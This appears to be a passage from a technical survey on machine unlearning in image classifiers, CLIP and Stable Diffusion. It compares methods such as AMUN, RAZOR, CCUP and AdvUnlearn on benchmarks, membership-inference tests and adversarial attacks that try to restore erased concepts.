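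Pseudo-labelling trains the model to assign each unwanted picture to the retained class that the original model ranks highest. After pseudo-labelling removed the bird-like classes, the model's features still supported 37.3% accuracy on birds, 13.4 points more than the features of a model trained without the 100 classes, even though its forget accuracy of 0.7% and retain accuracy of 78.6% suggest excellent unlearning. For DUCK, which moves the features of unwanted pictures towards the nearest wrong class, the gap is 9.7 points. These gaps are better grounds for suspecting residual knowledge than the CKA comparison, because they measure something the unlearned model can still do and the reference model cannot.

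Contrastive unlearning falls below the reference, but it also reduced retain accuracy to 43.4%, against 74.9% for retraining. SalUn's low scores reflect even worse damage. With 100 random classes removed, its retain accuracy was about 20%, and it still recognised 10.4% of the pictures it should have forgotten. However, Kim and colleagues ran SalUn without the retain set, whereas Fan and colleagues' version trains on both the retain and forget sets. The result shows how badly unlearning can go on this scale without retained data, but it is little evidence about the SalUn of the earlier experiments.

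### How much retrained models differ from one another

In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) removed one class from CIFAR-10 and trained ten ResNet-18 models from scratch without it, using different random seeds. On pictures of the missing class, the CKA between pairs of these models ranged from about 0.78 to 0.84. An unlearned model whose CKA with the retrained models fell in that range would be as similar to them as they are to one another.

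None of the seven methods that Yong and colleagues tested came close to the CKA range for retrained models. SCRUB had a CKA of 0.517 with the retrained models and SSD had 0.603, though both had a forget accuracy of 0% and a retain accuracy above 97%. The original model had 0.580. As a control, they compared another retrained model in the same way, and its CKA was within the range.

Ordinary variation between training runs therefore can't explain the result. This does not establish that the models remember the class, because damage also lowers CKA. UNSIR had a CKA of 0.017 here, and its retain accuracy was only 27.55%. A third method, Amnesiac, had a CKA of 0.087 with its retain accuracy almost intact, and its model was the hardest to reteach the class. The result still matters under the first view, which judges unlearning by closeness to retraining, because these models are close to a retrained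 model in their outputs but not in their features.

### Membership tests for classes and for single pictures

Some traces of a forgotten class also appear in the classifier's output probabilities. When shown a cat, a model retrained without cats will probably give most of its confidence to "dog" and little to "truck". The doctoral thesis *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2025) uses this pattern in a membership test called MIA-NN, which examines the probabilities given to the classes nearest the forgotten one. The test detects methods that only suppress the forgotten class's own probability.

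The thesis also proposes a remedy called Tilted ReWeighting, which divides the forgotten class's probability among the other classes, giving more to similar classes, and trains the model towards that distribution. On CIFAR-10, this brought the test results closer to those of retrained models than the best earlier method did, with a 46% smaller gap on MIA-NN.

The usual membership test is too crude to show whether a model has forgotten a class, because a badly damaged model has low confidence on all images, including those it should have forgotten. In Kim and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, gradient ascent scored 98% on the test, compared with 100% for retraining, even though it had cut accuracy on the retained classes to 11.4%.

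Feature tests don't help when the pictures to be forgotten are a random sample, because every good model separates cats from dogs, whether or not it has forgotten a particular cat picture. Kim and colleagues accept that CKA is not sensitive enough to detect the removal of a single picture. The evidence has to come from membership inference, and its reliability depends heavily on how good the test is.

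The common version applies one rule to all pictures, such as "confidence above 0.90 means that the model trained on it", even though some pictures are easy for any model and others are hard. Suppose models that never trained on a picture of an odd-looking cat give it an average confidence of 0.60, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and an unlearned model gives it 0.80. The rule counts the picture as forgotten because 0.80 is below 0.90, but the unlearned model's confidence is four standard deviations above that average. Such errors make the unlearning method look better than it is.

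U-LiRA, a version of the likelihood ratio attack for unlearning, makes a separate rule for each picture. The tester trains many "shadow" models on different parts of the data and runs the unlearning method on them. For a picture $x$, some shadow models trained on it and then unlearned it, while others never had it. If the model under test has confidence $s$ in the right label, the tester compares how likely that value is in the two cases:

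$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{p(s \mid x \text{ learned, then unlearned})}{p(s \mid x \text{ never in the training data})}.$$

A ratio above 1 points to an unlearned picture. If unlearning were perfect, the two distributions would coincide and the tester could only guess.

*Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024) found U-LiRA far more successful than a common-rule attack against every unlearning method it tested. The weaker attack had therefore exaggerated the methods' privacy, though it ranked them in much the same order. Some pictures were easier to identify after unlearning than before. *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (2023), which introduced SCRUB, had already described the basic test usually used in unlearning papers as "far from the state-of-the-art".

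Better tests have been adopted slowly partly because they take more computation. In *Deep Unlearn* (2024), a benchmark for image classifiers, the tester has to tune the unlearning method and also run it on the shadow models. A real attacker may not have the resources to do this. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) distinguishes tests that evaluate a method from attacks under realistic limits, such as access to outputs alone. A regulator checking whether a company has deleted someone's data would want the stronger test, because the regulator needs to know whether any trace is left.

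### AMUN and a change in the rankings

*AMUN* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran, 2025) starts from the observation that a model retrained without a random forget set still labels most of the images in that set correctly, but with less confidence than the images it trained on.

AMUN (Adversarial Machine Unlearning) targets only the model's confidence. For each image in the forget set, it looks for an adversarial example, a slightly altered copy that the model already mislabels. The search starts close to the original and doubles the allowed distance until it finds one. AMUN then fine-tunes the model on the retain set, the forget set with its correct labels, and the altered copies with the model's own wrong labels. Because each original and its nearly identical copy have different labels, the model has to become less confident in the small region around them. Test accuracy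 falls little because the model already gave those wrong answers before fine-tuning.

For the comparison, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues replaced the usual membership score with a stronger attack called RMIA. They report its AUC, the chance that the attack rates a random forget-set picture as more likely to have been in the training data than a random test picture. Guessing gives 50%. They ran each method 27 times, using three original models, three forget sets per model and three runs per set.

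| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, 10% to forget (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues) | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | Test accuracy | RMIA (AUC) | Average gap | Gap without retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 94.49 | 100.00 | 94.33 | 50.00 | 0 | 0 |
| AMUN | 95.45 | 99.57 | 93.45 | 50.18 | 0.62 | 1.94 |
| SalUn | 96.25 | 98.14 | 93.06 | 50.88 | 1.44 | 4.11 |
| Random labelling | 95.54 | 97.47 | 92.17 | 51.33 | 1.74 | 4.31 |
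| Fine-tuning | 95.16 | 96.64 | 92.21 | 52.08 | 2.06 | |
| $\ell_1$-sparse | 94.29 | 95.63 | 91.55 | 51.21 | 2.16 | |
| Gradient ascent | 98.94 | 99.22 | 93.39 | 60.96 | 4.28 | 68.53 |

Random labelling now has a smaller average gap than fine-tuning, 1.74 compared with 2.06. In Fan and colleagues' experiment its gap was larger, 7.15 compared with 3.78, mostly because its membership score was 24 points too high. The stronger attack only partly explains the reversal. AUC also has a narrow range here, since the attack reaches only 64.17% even when separating the retrained model's own training pictures from test pictures. A method that forgot nothing would therefore miss the target by about 14 points, which adds at most 3.5 to the average gap. Different settings for the methods may also have contributed.

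The same band makes small AUC differences easier to interpret. Gradient ascent, at 60.96%, has left 77% of the detectable difference in place. SalUn has left 6% and AMUN about 1%. AMUN also leads under the older membership test, so its first place doesn't depend on the choice of attack. (MUNBa's gap of 0.97 on CIFAR-10 used the older test, and cannot be set against AMUN's 0.62.)

Without the retain set, SalUn's AUC rises to 61.09% and its accuracy on the forget set to 100%, so it has changed the model very little. AMUN still lowers the AUC to 52.24%, but its test accuracy drops by almost three points.

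On the second view, this result is awkward because AMUN changes behaviour on single images almost exactly as retraining does, under a serious test. But the test measures only outputs, so it doesn't show what AMUN leaves in the features when it has to remove a whole class.

### Forgetting too much

A method can also miss the reference on the other side. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FaLW*, define over-forgetting picture by picture. With $\theta_u$ for the unlearned model, $\theta_*$ for the retrained one, $c$ for the correct class and $\tau$ for a small tolerance, the unlearned model has over-forgotten $x$ if

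$$p_{\theta_u}(c \mid x) < p_{\theta_*}(c \mid x) - \tau.$$

When SalUn was used to unlearn a random 20% of CIFAR-100, its confidence in the correct labels was consistently lower than the retrained model's, even though SalUn also trains on the retain set. Random labels would be expected to have this effect. The result is harder to reconcile with the last table, where SalUn labelled more of the forget set correctly than the reference did. A model can label more images correctly and still be less confident in the correct labels, but the different datasets and settings may also explain the discrepancy.

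Forget accuracy is an average, so it can equal the reference's despite such errors if they go in opposite directions. Real deletion requests tend to be lopsided, because one customer's pictures may come mostly from a few categories. Yu and colleagues built forget sets like this, and the methods typically forgot too little of the common classes and too much of the rare ones, with the largest errors on the rare ones.

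The proposed remedy, FaLW, weights each picture's forgetting loss by how much forgetting remains. It estimates this by comparing the model's confidence on the picture with its confidence on unseen pictures of the same class, so it doesn't need a retrained model.

### An experiment that would settle the dispute

For whole classes, the deciding experiment would compare probe results from unlearned models with those from a population of retrained models. It should remove a group of related classes, such as all the birds, so that the retrained models can't score highly because of features learned from similar classes. The experimenters would retrain at least ten models with different seeds and hold one out as a control. They would tune each unlearning method on its outputs alone, as the first view recommends, then train identical probes on every model.

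If the unlearned models' probe scores fell within the range of the retrained models' scores, with retain accuracy intact, good optimisation would have changed the features without an objective that targeted them. Scores well above that range would mean that matching the outputs had left knowledge of the class in the features. The probes should cover several depths of the network, because a class might disappear from the last features and survive in earlier ones. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) already compares models layer by layer with CKA. Varying the number of labelled pictures the probe receives would also help. A model whose features still group birds in a compact cluster should need only a few, while a retrained model would probably need many more.

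Gao and colleagues used the probe, and Yong and colleagues used the ten retrained models, but neither group tested MUNBa, the method for which supporters of the first view make their strongest claims. MUNBa can use random labels as its forgetting loss, and this same loss left SalUn's features almost unchanged on CIFAR-10. Balancing the gradients better does not directly push the features to change.

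## Can CLIP forget a class or a person and keep its zero-shot ability?

Changing the last layer can make a ResNet appear to forget a class, but this does not work with CLIP. Yamashita, Yamada and Shibata (2023), in *One-Shot Machine Unlearning with Mnemonic Code*, point out that no single connection in a model like CLIP corresponds to the class to be forgotten.

Deleting a phrase from the user's list achieves little, because the encoders don't change and anyone who types the phrase again gets the old result. *Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning* (2026) tests a close equivalent, setting one group's text vector to zero. Forget accuracy is then 0% by construction, and CLIP assigns the group's pictures to the nearest remaining groups.

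Forget accuracy also depends on which phrases the tester gives CLIP to choose from, a limitation that *Lifting Data-Tracing Machine Unlearning to Knowledge-Tracing for Foundation Models* (2025) mentions in connection with Oxford Pets. CLIP is far more likely to mislabel a beagle when the phrases include 36 other breeds than when the only alternative is "car".

Another difficulty is that concepts overlap in the shared space. In *Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning*, the average embeddings of the forgotten and retained groups had a cosine similarity of 0.929, and removing the forgotten group's direction from the image vectors left forget accuracy at 64.30%. The shape of the space may matter too. *Machine Unlearning in Hyperbolic vs. Euclidean Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) compares CLIP with MERU, a similar model whose space is curved to suit hierarchies of concepts. After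 both had unlearned "dog", CLIP still recognised some dogs, while MERU recognised none.

Finally, many systems reuse CLIP, so researchers mean at least three things when they write that it still generalises:

- It recognises new images of the classes or people that should stay.
- It performs as well as before on other datasets.
- Larger systems that contain it, such as image generators, still work.

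These can come apart. MUNBa made CLIP much better at the remaining pet breeds and slightly worse on ImageNet.

### Changing one encoder or both

A method can break the match between a picture and a phrase by moving the vector of either one. If it changes only the text encoder, the image features stay the same, and a search that starts from a photograph of a person will still find other photographs of them. If it changes only the image encoder, Stable Diffusion is unaffected. The choice of encoder also affects how much damage a method does. In Wu and Harandi's results on Oxford Pets, the ranking of the methods reversed between the two encoders.

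Some methods leave both encoders almost unchanged. *Zero-Shot CLIP Class Forgetting via Text-Image Space Adaptation* describes earlier work that fine-tuned both encoders on synthetic data. Its own method makes CLIP forget a class by adapting only the space the encoders share. This needs no images, but it would not affect a system that takes its features from an earlier layer of the image encoder.

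### SALMUBench and its invented people

SALMUBench includes a clean model trained without the invented people's private details, a reference that the Oxford Pets tests lacked. Selvas-Sala and colleagues created these people from 1,000 synthetic faces. They generated about 100 pictures of each face in varied settings and discarded the inconsistent ones, which left the 774 people. Each person has a name, city, phone number, email address, bank account number, job and blood type. Each picture's caption gives one of these facts, and a language model varied the wording so that an unlearning method could not succeed by suppressing a single sentence pattern.

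The forget set treats two groups of 387 people differently. For the first group, where the aim is to remove whole people, it contains all the data about a random half of them and none about the rest. For the second, it contains a random half of each person's picture-caption pairs. Over-erasure then shows up both in the people the forget set leaves out and in the facts it leaves out about people it includes.

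To measure leakage, the model sees a face and ranks 2,001 captions, of which one is right. With $r_i$ for the rank of the right caption, the score is the mean reciprocal rank,

$$\text{MRR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}.$$

The compromised model scores 0.236 and the clean model 0.001. Ranking the captions at random would give about 0.004. The clean model probably scores below chance because some of the wrong captions are ordinary descriptions, which match a face better than a phone number does.

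Selvas-Sala and colleagues adapted nine methods to CLIP. Three retrain the model, one on harmless captions, one on shuffled captions and one (fine-tuning) on 80,000 ordinary image-caption pairs. Two push the images and captions in the forget set apart, one by lowering their similarity directly and the other by gradient ascent. Descent to Delete adds calibrated noise to the weights. VLUnlearn, DELETE and CLIPErase combine a forgetting loss with terms that protect everything else. The middle columns of the table give average cosine similarities between images and captions.

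| SALMUBench (Selvas-Sala and colleagues) | Leakage (MRR) | Forgotten pairs | Other facts, same people | Other people | Faces with ordinary captions | ImageNet, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 0.001 | 0.142 | 0.143 | 0.143 | 0.331 | 63.3 |
| Compromised model | 0.236 | 0.322 | 0.321 | 0.321 | 0.305 | 63.8 |
| Harmless captions | 0.055 | 0.288 | 0.288 | 0.288 | 0.338 | 62.9 |
| Shuffled captions | 0.004 | 0.212 | 0.212 | 0.212 | 0.206 | 54.8 |
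| Lower similarity directly | 0.001 | −0.429 | −0.425 | −0.420 | −0.038 | 61.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.009 | 0.055 | 0.061 | 0.063 | 0.194 | 63.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.003 | 0.208 | 0.209 | 0.209 | 0.292 | 63.8 |
| Descent to Delete | 0.008 | 0.227 | 0.228 | 0.228 | 0.277 | 64.4 |
| VLUnlearn | 0.001 | 0.210 | 0.210 | 0.210 | 0.260 | 63.8 |
| DELETE | 0.001 | 0.022 | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.221 | 63.2 |
| CLIPErase | 0.001 | 0.023 | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.225 | 63.4 |

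VLUnlearn, DELETE and CLIPErase reduce leakage to the clean model's level and lose at most 0.6 points on ImageNet, so they solve the problem if only these two measures count.

The three similarity columns for private facts are almost the same in every row, so no method separated the facts it was supposed to remove from facts about people who had not requested removal. Selvas-Sala and colleagues criticise DELETE and CLIPErase for this because both push the similarities far below the clean model's. But VLUnlearn and fine-tuning also removed more than 60% of the similarity that the held-out pairs had gained in training, and fine-tuning did so without using the forget set. The methods seem to weaken CLIP's general tendency to match faces with captions of this kind. However, the benchmark reports only average similarities for the held-out pairs, so a model might still rank the right caption first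 for some of them.

### What the clean model adds

Without a reference, a lower similarity always looks like better forgetting. *CLIPErase* (2024) aims to make images and texts in the forget set no longer aligned, but this aim doesn't specify how low their similarity should go. The clean model, which has never seen the private pairs, gives them an average similarity of 0.142, so unlearning can stop there.

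The same applies when the model has to pick a face's name from the roughly 580 in the forget set. Random guessing would be right less than 0.2% of the time. The clean model is right 1.1% of the time and the compromised model 8.4%. The clean model presumably beats chance because it can match names to each person's apparent gender and ethnicity. After DELETE or CLIPErase, accuracy is 0.0%, so those models treat the forgotten people differently from strangers.

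These targets do not seem to be specific to one training run. A separate CLIP model, trained on another public collection of 400 million pairs, gives the private pairs a similarity of 0.149.

The clean model also makes it possible to test an unlearning method on a model that has nothing to forget. Gradient ascent lowered the clean model's similarity for the private pairs from 0.142 to −0.114, while ImageNet accuracy fell only from 63.3% to 62.9%. ImageNet has few classes that concern people, so its accuracy is a poor measure of damage to what CLIP has learned about faces.

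### RAZOR: choosing the layers to edit

If the damage comes from changing too much of the network, choosing the layers carefully should reduce it. Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026), in *RAZOR*, score each layer or attention head $l$, in both encoders, by

$$\phi(l) = \frac{\|g_l^f\|}{\|\theta_l\| + \varepsilon}\,\big(1 - \cos(g_l^f, g_l^r)\big)^{\alpha}.$$

Here $g_l^r$ is the gradient of the retain loss and $g_l^f$ is the gradient of a loss that RAZOR *raises* to forget, so forgetting and retaining conflict when the gradients point the same way. A layer scores highest when it matters a lot for the forget set and a step that forgets also helps the retain set. SalUn's mask uses only the forget set's gradient. RAZOR edits the layers that score above a threshold, sets each step size by trial on validation data, and adds more layers one at a time until the model has forgotten enough.

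The table gives forget accuracy, then retain accuracy. SSD dampens the weights that matter most for the forget set, LoTUS smooths the model's predictions, and SLUG edits a single layer.

| CLIP, % (Ranjan and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | LAION-400M |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 52.0 / 25.0 | 52.5 / 30.0 | 42.0 / 48.0 |
| LoTUS | 54.0 / 35.0 | 54.0 / 36.0 | 44.0 / 56.0 |
| SalUn | 97.0 / 83.0 | 88.0 / 84.0 | 48.0 / 88.0 |
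| SLUG | 67.5 / 87.5 | 68.0 / 88.0 | 48.0 / 88.0 |
| RAZOR | 52.5 / 89.0 | 53.5 / 92.0 | 40.0 / 94.0 |

RAZOR clearly has the best combination of forgetting and retention, but the numbers are hard to interpret. Ranjan and colleagues classify the images with prompts for the forgotten and the retained class. If there are only two prompts, guessing gives 50%, so RAZOR's forget accuracy of 52.5% on CIFAR-10 would be close to complete forgetting, and SSD's retain accuracy of 25% would be worse than guessing. The results also omit the unedited CLIP, although a separate stability score of 100% implies that RAZOR left retrieval on the retain set unchanged. The privacy leakage score is less useful because it measures how far image-caption similarities have moved, with zero as the ideal, so an unedited model would get a perfect score.

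The best evidence for choosing layers comes from comparing versions of the same method. On CIFAR-10, retain accuracy was 89% when the losses were applied only to the selected layers and 78% when they were applied to every layer, with about the same forget accuracy. Adding layers one at a time made almost no difference, as retain accuracy was 88.82% without it.

These results concern the images that should stay, but RAZOR doesn't report overall ImageNet accuracy, which would show how CLIP does on unrelated classes. Ranjan and colleagues also tested larger systems. They edited the image encoder of LLaVA, which answers questions about pictures, to remove one of ten celebrities at a time. LLaVA then recognised the removed celebrity in about 2% of cases on average, down from 97%. Its score on GQA, a set of questions about images, hardly changed, but its perception score on another test, MME, fell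 by 9%. They also edited Stable Diffusion's text encoder, with good results on ordinary prompts.

### Projecting a class out of the shared space

Two papers from Hewlett Packard Labs avoid training altogether. Mishra, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Selective, Controlled and Domain-Agnostic Unlearning in Pretrained CLIP*, take the text vector of each unwanted class and the vector of a synthetic image optimised to match it. If the columns of $U$ are an orthonormal basis for these vectors, they replace every image vector $h$ by

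$$h' = hP, \qquad P = I - UU^\top.$$

Since $P$ maps the class's text vector $t_c$ to zero, every picture has a similarity of exactly zero with the class's phrase. CLIP can predict the class only if all the other phrases score zero or less.

Projecting out one class can make CLIP mislabel a similar one. For example, let the vectors for "dog", "wolf" and "cat" be $(1, 0)$, $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(0, 1)$, and take a picture of a wolf at $(0.8, 0.6)$. Projecting out "dog" moves the picture to $(0, 0.6)$. Its similarity with "wolf" falls from 1 to 0.6, its similarity with "cat" rises from 0.6 to 1, and CLIP labels the wolf a cat. In CLIP's 512 dimensions, removing one class does much less damage, but the damage grows as more classes are removed.

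On PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches in seven classes, the projection removed three classes from all four styles. Accuracy on those classes fell from 93–100% to about 20%, while accuracy on the other four fell by less than one point. On DomainNet, the projection targeted 20 of 40 classes. Accuracy on them fell below 10% in all six styles, but accuracy on the retained classes also fell, by between 5 and 15 points. Mishra and colleagues describe retained accuracy as consistent, which fits the PACS results but not the DomainNet results.

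They also claim to remove a class from one style only, for example from photographs but not from sketches. Afterwards, accuracy on the three classes in PACS photographs was 5%, while accuracy in the other styles was unchanged because those images still go through the original matrix. Someone has to tell the system which style each image belongs to, and the model retains everything it learned. *Approximate Domain Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* finds that styles are highly entangled in the features of such models, so telling them apart is the difficult part of the task.

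The second paper, Mishra, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing CLIP Memories*, deals with the overlap between classes. Its method, CCUP, uses the text vectors of the retained classes too. With $T_f$ and $T_r$ for the two sets of vectors, it looks for the matrix $W$ that minimises

$$\|W - I\|_F^2 + \lambda\|WT_f\|_F^2 + \mu\|WT_r - T_r\|_F^2,$$

which has an exact solution. When 40% of the classes had to go, forget accuracy fell to almost zero on all four collections tested. Retained accuracy fell by 0.7 points on Caltech101, whose objects differ a lot, and from 60.18% to 50.30% on dog breeds. On a collection of bird species, with a quarter of them to forget, it fell from 38.50% to 25.60%. Mishra and colleagues also checked CCUP on other datasets after it had removed just three classes, and found losses of at most 2.3 points. So removing a few classes this way costs CLIP little elsewhere.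 They did not repeat that check after removing 40% of the classes.

Both papers report an "MIA" score, which is the fall in forget accuracy minus the fall in retain accuracy. Despite its name, it does not involve membership inference.

Neither paper used a linear probe. One would be worth trying, because the first paper's plots show that the forgotten classes still form clusters after the projection. Mishra and colleagues argue that these clusters are only local geometry that the model can no longer use. *SCOPE* (2026) describes probing the frozen features as the standard audit for class unlearning without the original data. Forgetting three classes removes at most six of the 512 directions, leaving at least 506 that a probe could use.

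### Wrong captions, where forgetting should help

Some image-text pairs collected from the web have text unrelated to the image. *Unlearning the Noisy Correspondence Makes CLIP More Robust* (Han, Wang et al., 2025) cites an estimate that this is true of at least 3% of pairs in CC3M, a widely used dataset. Its method, NCU, puts the worst-matched pairs in each batch in the forget set. For every caption, NCU learns a vector that means roughly "not this", and it trains the mismatched image towards that vector. For the other pairs, it relaxes CLIP's usual rule that an image matches only its own caption, because another caption in the batch may also describe the image.

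For a CLIP model trained on CC3M, ImageNet accuracy rose from 16.0% to 20.0%, and average accuracy on 15 other datasets rose from 25.1% to 28.2%. A stronger model, trained on 12 million pairs, rose from 40.6% to 43.4% on ImageNet. These results are broad evidence of better generalisation to other datasets. Forgetting the wrong pairs contributed more than relaxing the rule. On its own, the first brought the CC3M model to 19.2% on ImageNet, and the second brought it to 17.7%.

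Part of the gain may come from extra training. NCU trains the original model for eight more epochs, and Han and colleagues do not report a model trained for eight more epochs on the ordinary objective. Gradient ascent on the mismatched pairs, combined with further training on the rest, reached only 16.7%, which suggests that extra training doesn't explain all of the gain.

The result gives little reason to expect that deletion in general will improve CLIP, because a wrong caption makes the model worse but a true phone number does not. Han and colleagues also do not measure whether the model has forgotten the wrong pairs, so they have shown that CLIP improved but not that the deletion succeeded.

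### Safe-CLIP and the price of safety

*Safe-CLIP* (2023) was an earlier attempt to remove a much broader target, sexual and other unsafe content. A language model trained to convert between safe and unsafe sentences wrote the text for the training data, and an image generator made matching pictures. Fine-tuning on these data weakens the link between unsafe inputs and the unsafe regions of CLIP's embedding space. *Safe-CLIP* tests the fine-tuned model on retrieval, captioning and image generation, so its claim to generalise rests mainly on larger systems that use CLIP. How well such encoders protect a generator under attack is a separate question.

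Later work by Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues (2025), *SafeR-CLIP*, found that fine-tuning CLIP for safety often significantly reduces its general performance, including its zero-shot ability. They attribute this to forcing each unsafe concept towards one safe target chosen in advance, which may be far away in CLIP's embedding space, so that the move shifts other concepts too. SafeR-CLIP instead moves each unsafe concept towards its nearest safe alternative, and recovers up to 8.0% in zero-shot accuracy over earlier methods. This figure is a best case, but it shows that some of the loss came from the choice of target and was avoidable.

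### No attack on CLIP itself

None of the experiments with MUNBa, SALMUBench, RAZOR, the two projections or NCU included a search for a phrase or an image that makes the unlearned CLIP recognise its target again. Wu and Harandi attacked Stable Diffusion, not CLIP. Ranjan and colleagues leave adversarial robustness to future work.

One milder test is to compress the model after unlearning. When Ranjan and colleagues stored the weights with only four bits each, RAZOR's forget accuracy on CIFAR-10 barely moved, but SSD's rose from 52.0% to 62.5%, so ordinary compression can undo some forgetting. Another mild test, in SALMUBench, uses captions reduced to a name and a private detail. Their similarity with the right face is 0.183 in the compromised model and 0.151 in the clean one, but fine-tuning and VLUnlearn raised it to about 0.21. The benchmark does not pair these captions with the wrong faces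 for comparison, so the increase may only mean that short, odd captions now match every face better.

The obvious attack on a forgotten class would replace its phrase with a vector fitted to labelled pictures. Zero-shot classification is linear in the normalised image features, with the text vectors as weights, so this attack is a linear probe, and the labelled pictures supply part of the answer. SALMUBench would allow a fairer attack on private facts. A tester could fit a small correction on the held-out people to restore the match between faces and private captions, then apply it to the forgotten people, whose details played no part in the fitting. If leakage rose well above the clean model's 0.001, the details must have survived in the weights. Since all nine methods weakened the held-out and forgotten pairs by the same amount, one correction has a fair chance of restoring both.

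Nobody has built such a pair of models for an ordinary class. This would require training a clean CLIP, without any pictures or captions of, say, terriers, and testing on the breeds most like them. *ICED* (2026) already has suitable test sets, with 17 groups of ImageNet classes that each contain one subgroup to forget and three related ones to keep. The clean model's accuracy on terriers would then be the target for forget accuracy.

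## How much image quality does resistance to adversarial prompts cost?

Researchers have hardly attacked unlearned CLIP models, but they have attacked unlearned image generators in many ways, with conflicting results on how much robustness reduces image quality. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against MUNBa in only 3.52% of attempts, and MUNBa's FID was almost unchanged, so a good method can perhaps resist attacks without losing image quality. In Lu and colleagues' tests, though, the methods that best resisted textual inversion, including STEREO, were also the worst at drawing unrelated objects. This would be expected on the second view, because if the concept is still in the weights, blocking every input that can produce it means changing weights that other concepts share.

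### A retrained classifier under attack

Classifiers again have a reference. In *RUB*, the Robust Unlearning Benchmark, Xuan and Li (2025) made ResNet-50 models forget a tenth of their classes and then attacked them. The attacker has full access to the model before and after unlearning, and may change each pixel of a forgotten picture by at most 8/255 of its range, a change people barely notice. Each table cell gives forget accuracy without the attack, then with it.

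| Forget accuracy, % (Xuan and Li) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Random labelling | 0 / 5.82 | 3.20 / 51.53 | 2.09 / 99.78 |
| SalUn | 0 / 7.13 | 4.13 / 61.57 | 5.95 / 99.98 |
| $\ell_1$-sparse | 0 / 98.30 | 1.30 / 99.77 | 45.99 / 99.99 |
| Fine-tuning | 20.55 / 99.96 | 0.48 / 99.28 | 79.01 / 99.99 |

The attack never succeeded against the retrained model, even with twice the permitted change. On the two CIFAR datasets, the retrained model was also as accurate on test images as the original (94.14% against 94.13% on CIFAR-10), so a classifier can forget robustly without losing test accuracy.

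The retrained network still has an output for the missing class, but it probably scores 0% because every training picture taught it to lower that output, and small changes to the pixels can't raise it again. Its features may still separate the class, as Gao and colleagues' linear probe showed for ResNet-18, but the attack only tests how easily the old label comes back. By this test, SalUn looks fairly robust on CIFAR-10, at 7.13%, although it left ResNet-18's features almost unchanged.

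### AdvUnlearn: attacking the model while it unlearns

Nobody can retrain Stable Diffusion to measure how much image quality is lost to robustness, so researchers have to compare defences with one another. *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) takes its defence, adversarial training, from image classification. Adversarial training makes a model robust by attacking it throughout training and correcting each failure.

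Their method, AdvUnlearn, alternates between two steps. It first searches for an input $c^*$ that makes the current model predict the same noise as the original model predicts for the erased concept. Then it updates the weights to erase the concept at that input, with ESD's loss, and repeats the cycle 1,000 times. The update minimises

$$\ell_{\text{ESD}}(\theta, c^*) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{\tilde c}\,\big\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t, \tilde c, t) - \epsilon_{\theta_o}(z_t, \tilde c, t)\big\|^2.$$

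The second term protects ordinary prompts $\tilde c$ by penalising the model when its noise prediction for one of them moves away from the original model's. There are 243 such prompts, each consisting of "a photo of" followed by an everyday object, and a language model had screened out any related to the target.

| Nudity erased from Stable Diffusion 1.4 (Zhang and colleagues) | Part trained | Attack success | FID |
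|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | | 100% | 16.70 |
| ESD | U-Net | 73.24% | 18.18 |
| ESD with attacks, no protection | U-Net | 43.48% | 26.48 |
| AdvUnlearn | U-Net | 64.79% | 19.88 |
| ESD | Text encoder | 3.52% | 59.10 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 21.13% | 19.34 |

The three U-Net methods show the trade-off expected under the second view. Adding attacks to ESD cut the attack success rate by 30 points but raised the FID by 8. The penalty on ordinary prompts restored most of the image quality but lost most of the added robustness.

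Training the text encoder instead improved both numbers, probably because every adversarial prompt passes through the encoder. A robust encoder can turn many different prompts into harmless vectors before they reach the U-Net, which would otherwise have to respond safely to any vector the encoder might produce. Ordinary prompts also pass through the encoder, which would explain why ESD badly degraded image quality (FID 59.10) when it trained the encoder without the penalty. Zhang and colleagues also found that they had to train most of the encoder's layers to erase nudity, but only the first layer to erase an object or a style.

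AdvUnlearn still has a price. Its FID is 2.6 points above the unedited model's and its CLIP score fell from 31.1 to 29.0. SalUn was more robust in the same comparison, but had an FID of 33.62 and a CLIP score of 28.7. Narrower concepts cost less. For Van Gogh's style the attack succeeded 2% of the time against AdvUnlearn and 36% against ESD, with an FID of 16.96 and a CLIP score of 30.8. For churches it succeeded 6% of the time, at 18.06 and 30.5. (A rate of 2% is one success in 50, so the true rate could be anywhere from 0.4% to 10.5%.)

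The training also takes about 22 hours on one graphics card, at 79 seconds per cycle. A version with one search step instead of 30 takes about three and a half hours, and the attack succeeds against it 28.87% of the time.

These rates all come from UnlearnDiffAtk, which Zhang and colleagues chose because it was not part of AdvUnlearn's training. CCE ("circumventing concept erasure"), an attack based on textual inversion, succeeded more often, in 39.44% of attempts for nudity, 28% for Van Gogh and 24% to 48% for each of four objects.

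The trained encoder works in related generators without further training. It reduced the attack's success rate from 95.74% to 16.20% in Stable Diffusion 1.5, but only from 90.14% to 61.27% in DreamShaper, a customised model. The encoder offers little protection once the weights are public, however, because anyone with the files can easily swap the original back in.

### STEREO: search first, erase once

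*STEREO* (Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025) separates the search for adversarial inputs from the final erasure. The first stage, like AdvUnlearn, alternates between provisionally erasing the concept and looking for inputs that still produce it, but its purpose is to collect those inputs. To limit the damage to other images, the second stage erases the concept in a single round of fine-tuning, which steers the model away from all the collected inputs and towards an "anchor" concept that it should keep.

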